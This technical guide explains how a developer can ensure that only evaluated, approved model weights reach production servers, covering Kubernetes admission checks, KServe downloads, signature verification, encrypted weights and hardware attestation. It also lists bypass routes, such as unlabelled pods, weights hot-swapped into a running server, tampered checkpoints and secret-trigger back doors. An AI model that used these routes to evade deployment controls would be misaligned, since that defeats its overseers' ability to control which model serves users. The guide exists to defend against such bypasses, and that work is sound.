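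Isolation helps less when the attacker can change the source. Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, reports that on June 1 attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to bypass code review and compromise at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a September intruder who changed a release workflow to run whenever new code reached the main branch. Fourteen minutes later, the intruder changed it again so that it could publish unattended. In both cases the build system accurately recorded what it had built.

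Model training is open to the same kind of attack. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged colleagues' work by corrupting a checkpoint from which the training job later restarted. In such a case, the final model could still have accurate provenance and a valid signature from the training system.

The approval protects better against tampering after evaluation than before it. The gate blocks release 7 if someone alters it after the evaluators have tested it. If someone alters it earlier, the evaluators test the altered model. They might notice that it refuses fewer dangerous requests, but they would probably miss a back door that responds only to a secret phrase, and the approvers would then sign the altered model.

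The general remedy is to keep signing credentials out of reach of the code whose output they sign, and to require evidence from people and systems that an attacker can't control through a single break-in. For release 7, the service that holds the training system's key should compute the digests itself instead of signing those the training job reports. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads* proposes generating the short-lived keys in a central, hardened service. This would help protect the keys, but an attacker with a stolen identity token could still ask the service for a signature.

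Training jobs shouldn't share caches or writable checkpoint storage with less trusted work. A second person should review changes to the training code and to the workflow that triggers signing. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, similarly warns that attestations don't replace limits on who can start a publishing workflow.

Monitoring can catch some of the remaining attacks. Both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA says that an alert on packages from failed runs could have detected the attack within minutes. A model developer could similarly investigate any signature from a training run that failed or that nobody had scheduled.

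With these protections, an intruder would need to forge the evaluators' statement and obtain signatures from two approvers' hardware keys to replace release 7 after its evaluation. Corrupting the model before evaluation would require only access to the training system and a change that the evaluators miss, so isolation and code review matter most at that stage.

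## Where to check the approval on the way to the server

A request to start a job on Kubernetes can include the digest of the serving program's container image, so a gate can check the program before it runs. Model weights are often downloaded only after Kubernetes has accepted the job. For release 7, the invented chat model, the request might identify the serving program by its image digest, 3fe8…, but the model only by a path ending in "release-7".

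Even if engineers add the model's digest, 9c41…, the download might deliver different files, depending on how files reach the machine.

In KServe, an open-source serving platform, an engineer submits a short description of the service that includes the model's address. KServe turns this description into a pod, a group of containers that run together on one machine. It also adds an init container called the storage initializer, which has to finish before the main container starts. The storage initializer downloads the model into a folder that the pod's containers share, and the model server reads it from there. Kliukovkin points out that the download comes after every admission decision, so someone who takes over the storage bucket can make the pod serve whatever files they put there.

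### Four ways to deliver a model

Kliukovkin compared that path with three others, all of which package the model as an OCI image, the standard format for container images.

| Delivery path in KServe | What fetches the model | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can admission control tie the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object storage or a model hub | Storage initializer | No | No |
| OCI image through the initializer | Storage initializer | No | No |
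| Modelcar | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |

With a modelcar, KServe runs the model's image as an extra container beside the server, and the server reads the model's files from that container. The pod's specification lists this image the same way it lists the server's own. The container runtime, the program on each machine that downloads and runs images, then fetches the image listed in the specification.

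An image volume does the same without the extra container, because Kubernetes mounts the model's image as a read-only folder. *KEP-4639*, the proposal behind image volumes, lists serving large language model weights as one of their uses. KServe has merged Kliukovkin's code for mounting models this way, but the code needs a recent cluster. Image volumes became stable only in Kubernetes 1.36, and Kliukovkin expects many production clusters to lack them for years.

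For those older clusters, he wrote the path in which the storage initializer fetches the OCI image. This path is harder to check than the other two image paths, even though the model sits in the same registry under the same digest. The pod's specification contains the reference only as text for the initializer, and KServe's own code downloads the image later, after admission control. KServe's maintainers were still reviewing this path in July 2026.

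The two "yes" answers also depend on how the engineer refers to the image. A tag is a readable label such as "release-7", and anyone with write access to the registry can usually move it to another image. The sample in Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* uses a tag, "v2", so an engineer who copies it gets a reference that can point to a different image after the check. The gate should reject tags for models, or replace each one with a digest when it admits the job.

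A gate could also look up the current digests of files at an ordinary storage path during admission, but the files may change before they are downloaded. Kliukovkin concludes that only a component that handles the download itself can eliminate this gap between the check and the download.

Packaging also gives the model a second digest. Suppose the OCI image of release 7 has the digest 84f0…, but the approval contains 9c41…, the digest of the signed file list. A gate that compares the two will refuse the job even though the files are identical. The reviewers could add 84f0… to the approval, but someone has to confirm that the image contains the right files, since an engineer could have packed candidate 3 into it. The safest order is to package the model before the evaluation and have the evaluators test the packaged copy.

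### How much time cached images save

Kliukovkin measured the time to first prediction for every path except the unmerged one. A cold start is the first start on a machine. On a warm start, the machine still has the model's image from an earlier start, but the object-storage path has to download everything again.

| Median time to first prediction | 14 GB, cold | 14 GB, warm | 140 GB, cold | 140 GB, warm |
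|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 443.4 s | 11.4 s | 4,585.5 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | 363.3 s | 15.2 s | 4,603.0 s | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | 137.8 s | 128.4 s | 2,318.8 s | 2,441.6 s |

At 140 GB, a repeat start took 11.7 seconds with an image volume and 40.7 minutes with object storage. The first start took about twice as long with an image volume, because the container runtime writes the compressed package to disk and then unpacks it, while the storage initializer writes the files once. Two starts on the same machine took a total of 76.6 minutes with an image volume and 79.3 minutes with object storage.

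These figures come from the same single server as his hashing tests. He didn't test a cluster in which hundreds of machines request a new release at once. He also wrote the image-volume path he was testing. His tests left out an optional KServe feature that might have narrowed the gap by copying models from object storage to chosen machines in advance.

A larger limitation is that the real model inside his test files was tiny, so the server could respond without loading 140 GB into GPUs. A real server would have to read all 140 GB from disk. On his disk, that would add almost 20 minutes to both paths and reduce the image volume's advantage on repeat starts from 208-fold to roughly threefold. The image volume would still save 40 minutes on each repeat start.

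The 11.7-second start also depends on trusting the stored copy, because it leaves no time to hash 140 GB again. If an administrator altered the stored files on the machine, the change would probably go unnoticed until the files were next hashed. Kliukovkin assumes that the machine and its runtime are trustworthy, which is reasonable against a compromised bucket but not against every insider.

### Checking the image at admission

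Kubernetes lets administrators add their own checks through webhooks, programs it calls before accepting a request. A mutating webhook can edit the request, and a validating webhook can only accept or reject it. Two open-source tools, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, use webhooks to check image signatures.

Kyverno can do much of what the approval for release 7 requires. According to Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, a policy can look for an in-toto attestation of a given type, verify its signature and read its fields. The invented developer could therefore require a "model-approval" attestation whose permitted use is "public API". Kyverno's older type of image rule can also set how many of the listed signers must have signed, which suits a rule requiring two of three approvers. But Kyverno deprecated that type in version 1.19 in August and plans to remove it in version 1.20, expected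 in November (Kyverno, 2026). A developer starting now should write the two-approver rule as an expression in the newer type.

Finding the model's image is harder. In July, Kliukovkin wrote that both Kyverno and the policy-controller needed custom configuration to extract image references from volumes. According to Kyverno's documentation, the tool finds the images of pods automatically, and administrators can write expressions to find images in custom resources and other data. Neither the documentation nor the announcement of version 1.19 mentions image volumes. Administrators are used to such gaps. For example, the sample policy in SUSE's *Sigstore host capabilities*, written for another admission tool, checks the images of init containers separately.

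A developer should test the policy by submitting a job with a signed server and an unsigned model in an image volume. If the job starts, the policy is checking only the containers. A modelcar avoids this problem because its model is a container image. It takes about four seconds longer to start, but that delay may be acceptable until the tools can check image volumes.

Other defaults can weaken the check. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the policy-controller checks only the namespaces (sections of the cluster with their own settings) that an administrator has labelled for checking. Administrators can instead have it check every namespace except those they exclude. Kyverno's exception feature lets a job bypass a policy, so engineers who deploy models shouldn't be able to create exceptions. Kyverno's *Verify Images* explains that the older rule type caches a successful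 check for 60 minutes by default, so new copies of a model could start for up to an hour after reviewers deleted its approval from the registry.

The container runtime can also check signatures when it downloads an image. Kubernetes' *Verifying Container Image Signatures Within CRI Runtimes*, a 2023 blog post, argues for this because one compromised admission program could otherwise switch off enforcement for the whole cluster. It describes how CRI-O, one such runtime, reads a policy file on each machine and refuses to download an image without an accepted signature.

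But Kubernetes downloads an image only if it isn't already on the machine. Suppose a research job, which may run unapproved models, downloads candidate 3. A public API job on the same machine could then start candidate 3 from the stored copy without a signature check. The post proposed verifying the image again whenever a container is created. Admission control also helps, because it checks each new job regardless of what the machine has stored. Running research and public jobs on separate machines keeps them from sharing a stored copy.

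Kubernetes' *KEP-5365*, still in alpha in version 1.36, also lets operators see afterwards which image a pod received, by adding the mounted image's digest to the pod's status. A daily check could compare those digests with the current approvals and find models admitted through a misconfigured policy.

### The Model Validation Operator

Many developers keep models as ordinary files and don't want to repackage them. For these, Sigstore has the Model Validation Operator, a program that runs in the cluster and adds a signature check to chosen pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the procedure, which would work like this for release 7:

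1. The training system signs the model in the OMS format. The developer puts the files and the signature on storage that the cluster can mount as a folder.
2. An administrator creates a ModelValidation resource. It contains the paths of the model and the signature, the accepted signer, and the identity provider that must vouch for that signer.
3. An engineer submits a pod with the label "validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml" set to "true".
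4. The operator's mutating webhook sees the label, finds the ModelValidation resource for that namespace, and adds an init container to the pod.
5. The init container mounts the files, hashes them and verifies the signature.
6. If verification succeeds, the init container exits and the model server starts. Otherwise the init container reports an error, and the server never starts.

The check runs after Kubernetes has accepted the pod. In *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, an issue in the project's tracker, a contributor calls this approach asynchronous, in contrast to the policy-controller, which rejects an unsigned image immediately. The contributor thought it might be the best option, since an admission program would otherwise need its own access to the model's storage. However, Kubernetes reserves AI chips for the pod before its init containers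 run, so those chips are idle while the check hashes 140 GB.

As described, the operator verifies who signed the files but doesn't check for an approval, so candidate 3 would pass if the training system had signed it. To require approval, a developer would have to extend the init container to also fetch the approval attestation and apply the two-approver policy.

It also requires the files to be on a mounted volume already. With KServe's usual download, the added container would have to run after the storage initializer, or the folder would be empty. Kliukovkin considers this the operator's main limitation, because the operator has no built-in support for KServe's storage addresses or download code.

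Sigstore introduced the operator as an alpha version that allowed only one ModelValidation resource per namespace. Sigstore planned to add support for OCI images, connect the operator to the policy-controller, and better separate teams' settings. Red Hat now distributes the operator as part of a product, with version 1.3.1 in its catalogue. That makes it easier to get support, but it doesn't show that the planned features exist. In their June conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Ayushi and Sharma (2026) still listed quantized models and models with merged adapters among the cases where verification breaks.

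### Why the label needs a second rule

The operator verifies models only for labelled pods, although Red Hat's catalogue describes it as admitting only models with proven authenticity and integrity. If an engineer forgets the label, the webhook does not check the pod and the server starts with unverified files. Adding the label later does not help, because the operator acts only when Kubernetes creates a pod.

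The developer therefore needs a second rule that rejects unlabelled pods. Nirmata's *Unlocking the Future of Kubernetes Policy as Code With Kyverno* mentions that Kyverno can enforce required labels. Ayushi and Sharma similarly use the operator to verify models and Kyverno to block workloads that refer to unsigned ones.

A practical rule might require the label on any pod that requests AI chips, since a large model is of little use to the public without them. Research jobs would then need their own namespace and approvals. Requiring the label on every pod would break databases and web servers that have no model to verify, while requiring it only in the public API's namespace would let an engineer start the model in another one.

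A label alone is weak evidence that the check will run. If the operator has crashed and its webhook fails open, Kubernetes may accept a labelled pod without adding the init container. Validating webhooks run after all edits to the pod, so the second rule can check that the init container is present and uses the approved verification image.

A hurried or malicious engineer could also defeat the check without removing it. The ModelValidation resource might point to release 7 in one folder while a launch flag makes the server load candidate 3 from another. Comparing the job's flags with the signed configuration catches this. The engineer might instead edit the resource to name themselves as the accepted signer, so only the gate's administrators should have permission to change it, and only with a second person's agreement.

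### Verification in KServe's downloader

Kliukovkin's proposed check, RFC 5789, wouldn't need a label. It would add verification to the storage initializer, which handles everything KServe downloads from object storage or a model hub. An engineer would list an expected digest, a signature policy or both in the service's description. The initializer would hash the files as they arrived and stop the pod if they didn't match. Hashing added almost no delay on his test server.

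In its enforcing mode, the check would also stop the pod if the signature file was missing or the verifier crashed. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could avoid verification by deleting the signature. The attacker could still corrupt the files to stop new copies from starting, and Kliukovkin accepts that risk.

The proposal also compares the model's name, and its version where there is one, to keep out old releases and other models from the same signer. It leaves image volumes and modelcars to admission control, on the grounds that two partly trusted checks of the same image would be worse than one. It postpones the path that fetches OCI images through the initializer, although Kliukovkin says that path needs the check most.

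The proposal assumes that the service's description is trustworthy, which is sensible if the main danger is a compromised bucket. But a sign-off gate often has to constrain the person who writes the description. An engineer who wants to launch candidate 3 could enter candidate 3's digest, and the initializer would find a match. The expected digest therefore has to come from a signed approval, or admission control has to compare it with one before the pod starts.

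KServe's community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026, and Kliukovkin warned that the design might change. Until KServe adopts the proposal, a developer who uses KServe's ordinary downloads has to either build this check or move the models to image volumes.

### Checking inside the model server

The last place to check is the model server, which reads the weights into the chips' memory. It can hash the bytes it is about to use, fetch the approval for that digest and refuse to continue without one. This comes closest to Maruseac's advice, quoted by OpenSSF, to verify a model "every time you use it", because the check runs at every load, however the files arrived.

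| Where the check runs | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission control | The digests in the job request | Files that a program downloads after admission |
| Operator's init container | Files on a mounted volume | Pods without the label, and later changes to the files |
| KServe's storage initializer, as proposed | Files as they download | Models in image volumes or modelcars, and later changes |
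| Model server | The bytes it is about to run | A different or modified server program |

The engineer may be able to bypass the server check by choosing the server, since someone could start an older version without the check or a different serving program. Admission control can prevent this by restricting the public API to container images that contain the check. Admission control can't inspect the downloaded bytes, but the server can. For release 7, these two checks are probably the best combination.

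A server check takes more engineering work than a webhook. A developer that runs several serving programs has to add the check to each one and keep every list of accepted signers up to date. The check may add little time if the server hashes the weights as it reads them. Developers who can't modify their serving program can run a small verification program first, in the same container. This leaves a short gap between verification and the server reading the files, but verification still runs whenever the container starts.

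This kind of check can be routine. KitOps, an open-source tool for packaging models, recomputes the SHA-256 digest of each part of a package whenever someone downloads or unpacks it.

Even a check inside the server gives customers no evidence of which model answered them. Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not a model's output.

### Files that change after the check

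A check that runs before the server reads the files leaves a gap in which someone can replace them. Kliukovkin acknowledges this gap in his proposal, where the storage initializer verifies the model once and leaves it in a folder that the pod's containers share. A malicious container in the same pod could then change the files, as could an administrator with permission to run commands inside the pod's containers.

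KServe reduces the danger by giving the server read-only access to the folder, but another container may still be able to write to it. The gate can reject pods with containers that aren't on an approved list, and the cluster can withhold permission to run commands in serving pods. Engineers use that permission to diagnose faults, so the developer may need to grant it temporarily and replace the pod afterwards.

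The gap is wider if the files stay on shared storage. The Model Validation Operator checks a mounted volume or bucket in place, and other pods may be able to write to it. Sigstore's instructions include an optional step where an engineer mounts the model's volume in a separate pod to sign the files. An attacker with similar access could wait until the init container had verified release 7, then overwrite it with another model before the server finished loading.

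One remedy is to copy the files to the machine's own disk, hash the copy and load only that copy. Another is to mount the storage read-only everywhere except in the job that publishes new releases. An image volume has much the same effect, because every container in the pod gets read-only access to an image that the registry identifies by digest.

Periodic checks can find changes that these measures miss. According to Kliukovkin, the operator has a prototype mode in which an extra container keeps verifying the files while the server runs. This can alert the security team, but it checks only the files on disk. If someone swaps them, lets the server load the wrong model and puts the originals back, the next check will pass. Hashing the data as the server loads it avoids this problem.

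### Restarts

Suppose the server for release 7 runs out of memory and crashes. Kubernetes restarts the server's container in the same pod, but it doesn't run the init containers again. The server then reads whatever is in the shared folder, which may have changed since the check days earlier. Admission control doesn't run either, because nobody has submitted a new pod.

The approval may have changed too. If the reviewers withdrew it on Monday, a server that crashes on Tuesday could restart and continue serving the model. A check in the server's own start-up procedure handles both problems, because it hashes the files and looks up the current approval before every load. If the server can't include this check, the developer can have a monitoring program delete any pod whose server has restarted. The replacement pod then has to pass admission control and the init container's check.

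Caching earlier results can avoid hashing 140 GB after each crash. Kliukovkin recommends keying the cache to the model's digest and never to its address, since the files at an address can change. Even then, a cached result shows only that the files had that digest when they were last hashed. It is safe to reuse for a read-only image but not for a folder that others can write to.

### Weights sent to a running server

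Some serving programs can load an adapter or replace the whole model on command, without restarting. This is convenient for a service that hosts adapters for many customers, and reinforcement learning systems often use it to send freshly trained weights to the machines that generate text. Because the command doesn't create a new pod, neither the admission webhook nor an init container runs. An engineer could start release 7 with a valid approval and replace it with candidate 3 a minute later.

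The simplest countermeasure for the public API is to turn the feature off. Programs often control the feature with a launch flag, and the signed configuration can require that flag to be off. The developer should also block the server's administrative commands at the network level, in case the program accepts them even when the flag is off.

A service that needs adapters has to put the check in the loading function. When the server receives a command to load a new adapter, it downloads the adapter, computes its digest and looks for that digest in the list of adapters approved for release 7. If the developer accepts any adapter that its fine-tuning service has signed, the server should also check that the signed record names release 7 as the base model.

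Weights that arrive directly over the network are harder to check because there may be no files to hash. The server could hash the data as it arrives, but a training job may send new versions every few minutes, much faster than anyone could evaluate them. Such a job belongs on research machines that have no connection to customers. When training ends, the developer saves the final weights as files, evaluates them, and starts them on the public cluster as a new release with its own approval.

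## Withholding the decryption key from unapproved servers

Neither admission control nor a check inside the model server can stop an engineer from copying the 140 GB of release 7, the invented chat model, to a spare machine outside the cluster and loading it with a program that doesn't check for approval.

In a stronger design, the developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a key service. The service releases the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved serving software and asks for an approved model. A server that omits the admission check therefore cannot read the weights.

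Companies have developed this design mainly to keep weights or users' prompts secret. To enforce a sign-off, a developer has to make the approval another condition for releasing the key.

### Encrypted weights and protected memory

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper that Anthropic wrote with a security company now called Irregular, sets out a reference design. It uses envelope encryption, in which the developer encrypts the model with a random data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside the key service:

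C = Enc(K_data, weights)

W = Enc(K_service, K_data)

The model store keeps C and W together. A server that needs the model sends only W to the key service, so the service handles a few dozen bytes instead of 140 GB. Each model should have its own data key. If release 7 and candidate 3 shared a key, a server that obtained it for release 7 could also decrypt the candidate.

Encryption gives little protection if the server's administrator can read the key or the weights from memory. The server therefore runs in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware disables debugging tools and keeps even the operating system's kernel from reading the program's memory. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which runs ordinary programs.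 Several cloud providers rent out these confidential virtual machines.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The key service still needs evidence that the machine asking for the key is such an environment and runs the right program. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure for Kubernetes. Combined with the white paper's key exchange, it would work like this for release 7:

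1. **Measurement.** While the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a register in a security chip. Software can extend the register but can't set it to a chosen value:

   rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

   Here cᵢ is the i-th piece, such as the firmware, the operating system or the serving program. A malicious program that loads late can't erase the record of its own loading.
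2. **Challenge.** The server asks for release 7's data key. The key service replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. **Signed report.** The server generates a temporary key pair in protected memory, and the hardware signs the measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key together:

   report = Sign(k_chip, (r, nonce, pk_temp))

The chip's manufacturer certifies k_chip. The key service checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values that the developer recorded for its approved software. In NVIDIA's version, the verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a GPU in an unapproved state. If these checks pass, the service recovers the data key from W and encrypts it with pk_temp. Only the protected environment has the matching private key, so a program that relays the message can't read it. The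 server then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

The nonce prevents someone from recording a genuine report and sending it again from another machine. Including pk_temp in the report prevents an attacker from forwarding a genuine server's report but supplying their own public key to receive the answer.

### Adding the approval

These steps verify which software is running, but not which model it will load. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the program in the protected environment to be "agnostic to the model architecture and weights", so it can load many models without changes. A server about to load candidate 3 would therefore produce the same measurements as one about to load release 7.

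The approval has to enter at the key service. Its rule could be:

```
release_key(model_digest, report, approval, evaluation, now):
  require report has a valid signature from accepted hardware
  require report.nonce    == the nonce sent for this request
  require report.software is on the list of approved software
  require report.debug    == off

  job = the service identity allowed to report.software,
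        model_digest, report.container, report.configuration
  require job, approval and evaluation pass the admission policy

  record the release
  send data key and model_digest, encrypted to report.temporary_key
```

Ordinary admission control compares the approval with digests an engineer wrote in a job request. Here the container's digest comes from a report that the hardware signed, so the engineer can't misstate it. The same is true of the configuration if the machine measures it at start-up.

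The key service sends the model's digest along with the key because successful decryption doesn't prove which model the files contain. Someone who handles release 7's data key while preparing the files could use it to encrypt candidate 3. The loader should therefore hash the decrypted files and stop if the hash doesn't match 9c41…, the digest in the approval. The key service can rely on this check because the hardware measurement covers the loader's code.

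### What changes for the gate

An overnight batch job, a partner's cloud or a forgotten workstation gets the decryption key only if it runs approved software, whether or not the people who set it up remembered the admission check. The Model Validation Operator lets a pod without the right label start unchecked, but when the weights are encrypted, the same mistake leaves the server unable to read the model.

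Withdrawing an approval also becomes more effective. The key service refuses later requests, including those from restarted servers that need to fetch the key again. A server that is already running, however, keeps the key in memory. If the developer destroys release 6's data key, every encrypted copy becomes permanently unreadable, including copies the developer has lost track of.

The key service is a new point of failure, because no server can start while it is down. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. That would suit a model with a few fixed servers better than a public API that adds machines whenever traffic rises.

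Encryption controls who can read release 7 but doesn't prevent someone from serving another model. An engineer with an unencrypted copy of candidate 3 needs no key to run it. To keep candidate 3 from customers, the developer also has to stop customer requests from reaching servers that haven't passed attestation. Apple has built its cloud service around a similar condition.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

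Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for iPhones, iPads and Macs. PCC withholds users' requests from unapproved servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of the design, explains that the user's device encrypts each request so that it can be decrypted only by servers whose attested measurements match a software release in a public, append-only log. If an Apple engineer started a server with unlogged software, users' devices would not send it any requests.

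Because the check runs on the device, Apple's data-centre staff can't waive it by editing a policy on a server. They would have to add the new software to the log, where outsiders could see it. PCC servers also lack remote shells and debugging tools, so staff can't alter the software while it runs.

Apple protects the model files on each server with the same integrity mechanism as the code, so altered weights should fail that check. But Apple promises to include the measurements of "all code" in the public log and doesn't mention weights, so an outsider can't assume that a log entry identifies the model.

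In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software and sent the service their own queries. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, and concluded that one model had answered all their queries between December 2025 and early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January. Researchers can't rebuild Apple's binaries from source, and the team found that the service behaved differently from the published source code in some respects. Even when a measurement identifies a binary exactly, someone still has to establish what that binary does.

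A developer faces the same problem when it approves a loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as one remedy.

### Anthropic's confidential inference

Confidential inference means running a model so that its weights, users' data or both stay encrypted except inside protected hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system the company was developing. Most of the inference server, which may change often, runs outside the trusted part. It sends encrypted data to a small loader on a separate virtual machine, and only the loader can decrypt it. The loader passes the data to the AI chips and returns encrypted results.

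The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A keyserver releases the decryption keys after checking the loader's measurements. Keeping the trusted part small simplifies approvals, since engineers can update the rest of the server without changing the measurements that the keyserver checks.

As in the white paper, the hardware measures the loader, not the model. But Anthropic raises the possibility of requiring a safety classifier's signature before the loader runs inference. In the invented example, this could enforce a safeguard that a digest of the weights can't, because without its classifiers release 7 would load but wouldn't answer requests. Anthropic described the work as early research and didn't promise any of these features.

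### Encrypted models on Kubernetes

KServe has merged support for encrypted models. According to Kliukovkin, its storage initializer recognizes files in the standard JSON Web Encryption format and decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment. He considers this only half of the solution, because encryption controls who can read a model but doesn't verify that it is the one the operator approved.

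KServe's proposed signature check does not specify whether to sign the encrypted or the decrypted files. Anyone can check a signature on the encrypted files without the decryption key, but the developer has to sign again whenever it changes that key. A signature on the decrypted files stays valid when the key changes, though only a program that has the key can verify it. For a sign-off, the decrypted files are the better choice because they are what the evaluators tested.

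NVIDIA's design also delivers the model encrypted, and its *Architecture Summary* explains that the model is decrypted only after the key is released. The evidence covers the processor, the GPU, the guest system, the serving program and the runtime policy, but not the model files.

| Design | What an unapproved server can't read | Software | Model files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Users' requests | Measured and publicly logged | Integrity-protected on the server, but Apple promises to log only code |
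| Anthropic's design | Weights and users' data | Loader measured | Not measured |
| NVIDIA's Kubernetes design | Weights | Measured, with the GPU's state | Not in the listed evidence |
| KServe's encrypted models | Weights | Depends on the trusted environment | No signature check yet |

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes a research platform that could narrow this gap by putting a digest of each pod's specification into the hardware-signed report. If the specification refers to an image volume by digest, the report would indirectly identify the model too.

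### Trust in the hardware

All of these designs depend on the chip maker. If an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing keys or finds a flaw that allows forged reports, the key service can't distinguish a fake environment from a real one. Using an outside verifier doesn't always remove this dependence. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a hosted model service that uses Intel Trust Authority as its independent verifier, so on servers with Intel processors, Intel both makes the hardware and checks the evidence from it.

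Apple reduced its reliance on any single vendor when it extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. The attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

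Researchers have published attacks on several kinds of trusted hardware. Some infer secrets from side effects such as timing or memory access, and others require physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* and the Atlas paper by Spoczynski and colleagues both exclude both kinds of attack from what their designs protect against. Apple takes more precautions against physical attacks. It photographs the components of its PCC servers at high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data centre.

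These attacks are far beyond the ability of a hurried employee who wants to skip a review. They matter more if the developer places release 7 in a partner's data centre, where other people control the machines, or expects a government to try to steal it.

### AI chips and speed

The protection must also cover the chips that run the model. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data internally and attest to their own state. Others depend on the main processor to restrict access to them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is not fully secure. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing and that it would rely partly on its compute providers for physical security.

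Support in ordinary cluster software is also new. Red Hat offers GPU protection for confidential containers as a Technology Preview, with NVIDIA's Hopper generation as the main supported platform. Release 7 would need several GPUs that exchange data constantly, and the white paper does not cover the security of those connections. A developer should test its exact arrangement of chips before relying on the design.

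There is little public evidence about the slowdown for a model of this size. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work that found less than 10% overhead when fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's trusted environments. Those environments protect the CPU, so the figure may not apply to a group of GPUs.

Purely mathematical protection wouldn't need trusted hardware, but it is much slower. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open confidential serving system, mentions a method that computes on encrypted data and produces about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

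### Administrators of the key service

Whoever can edit the key service's policy can give themselves the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and grants access to them with one policy edit. NVIDIA assigns key release to a separate authority that doesn't administer the cluster by default, but its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator within that authority.

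| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account, may be able to get the key |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud account's administrators can't edit the policy | The developer has to build and secure the service |
| Inside the trusted environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, partly because some environments have no permanent storage |

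As with the gate's other controls, editing the policy or the list of approved loaders should require two people, neither from the team that launches models.

Anthropic is also exploring keyservers that other parties run independently. A developer could use two of them by splitting the data key:

K_data = A ⊕ B

Here A is random, ⊕ combines the two values bit by bit, and neither half by itself reveals anything about the key. The developer's service would hold A, and an independent body, such as one answering to a board committee, would hold B. Each would check the approval before releasing its half, so the company's leaders couldn't start release 7 from its encrypted files alone. An outage at either service would stop new servers from starting.

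Administrators also have to keep the list of approved software current, which includes removing a loader's measurements when the developer retires it. If a loader retired because of a security flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start it, obtain the key through the normal approval check and exploit the flaw to extract the weights.

### Readable copies on other machines

Encryption doesn't protect unencrypted copies made earlier. Training usually takes place outside a trusted environment, so the finished weights of release 7 exist in readable form on the training cluster before anyone encrypts them. Readable copies may also exist in backups and on the machines of the evaluators and the engineer who made the quantized copy. Anyone who can read one of these copies can run the model without the decryption key.

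Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. A developer can secure the training machines as well as it can, encrypt the weights, and then destroy the unencrypted copy, or it can train and encrypt the model inside a trusted environment from the start. The second gives more protection but requires confidential hardware across the whole training cluster.

Destroying the unencrypted copies of the weights is cheaper but hard to complete, because researchers still need the weights for fine-tuning and further tests. The developer could let researchers decrypt the model only on research machines that run measured software and can't serve customers. Until then, the key service controls decryption on the production servers, but only ordinary access permissions protect the weights on the research cluster.

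## Running the gate and showing that it holds

A company that already serves models can't switch on a gate everywhere in one day. Most of its models have no signed approval yet, so the gate would refuse to restart them, and the first machine failure could cause an outage. The developer of release 7, the invented chat model, could introduce the gate in five steps:

1. List every place that can serve a model.
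2. Sign the models already in use.
3. Run the gate in warning mode, in which it reports problems but starts the model anyway.
4. Enforce the check one service at a time.
5. Close the remaining exceptions.

In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues also recommend introducing such controls one at a time, because an error in one can take a service down.

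### Listing and signing what is already running

The teams that run the main clusters can list most of the places where models run. To find the rest, the developer can compare their list with records of AI-chip purchases and rentals, the model store's download logs, and the network routes that lead to customers. For each place, the inventory should include which model is running, who can start another, and which users or systems a model there could reach.

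Spradlin and colleagues recommend making deployment decisions at a choke point, which every deployment request has to pass through. The Kubernetes control plane can serve as one, but only if the worker machines take instructions from nothing else. If an engineer can log in to a worker machine and start the serving program by hand, the inventory should list that as a separate route.

Next, the developer signs manifests for the models in use. This is quick, since hashing 140 GB at 1 GB per second takes under three minutes. The approvals take longer, and the project team may be tempted to request them for every model that is running. If candidate 3 had been serving customers by mistake, this would make it an approved release.

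Reviewers should instead look for the record of the original decision on each model, and sign only if they can confirm that the evaluators tested the same files. If a model has no such record, they could approve it temporarily, perhaps for 30 days, while the evaluators test it.

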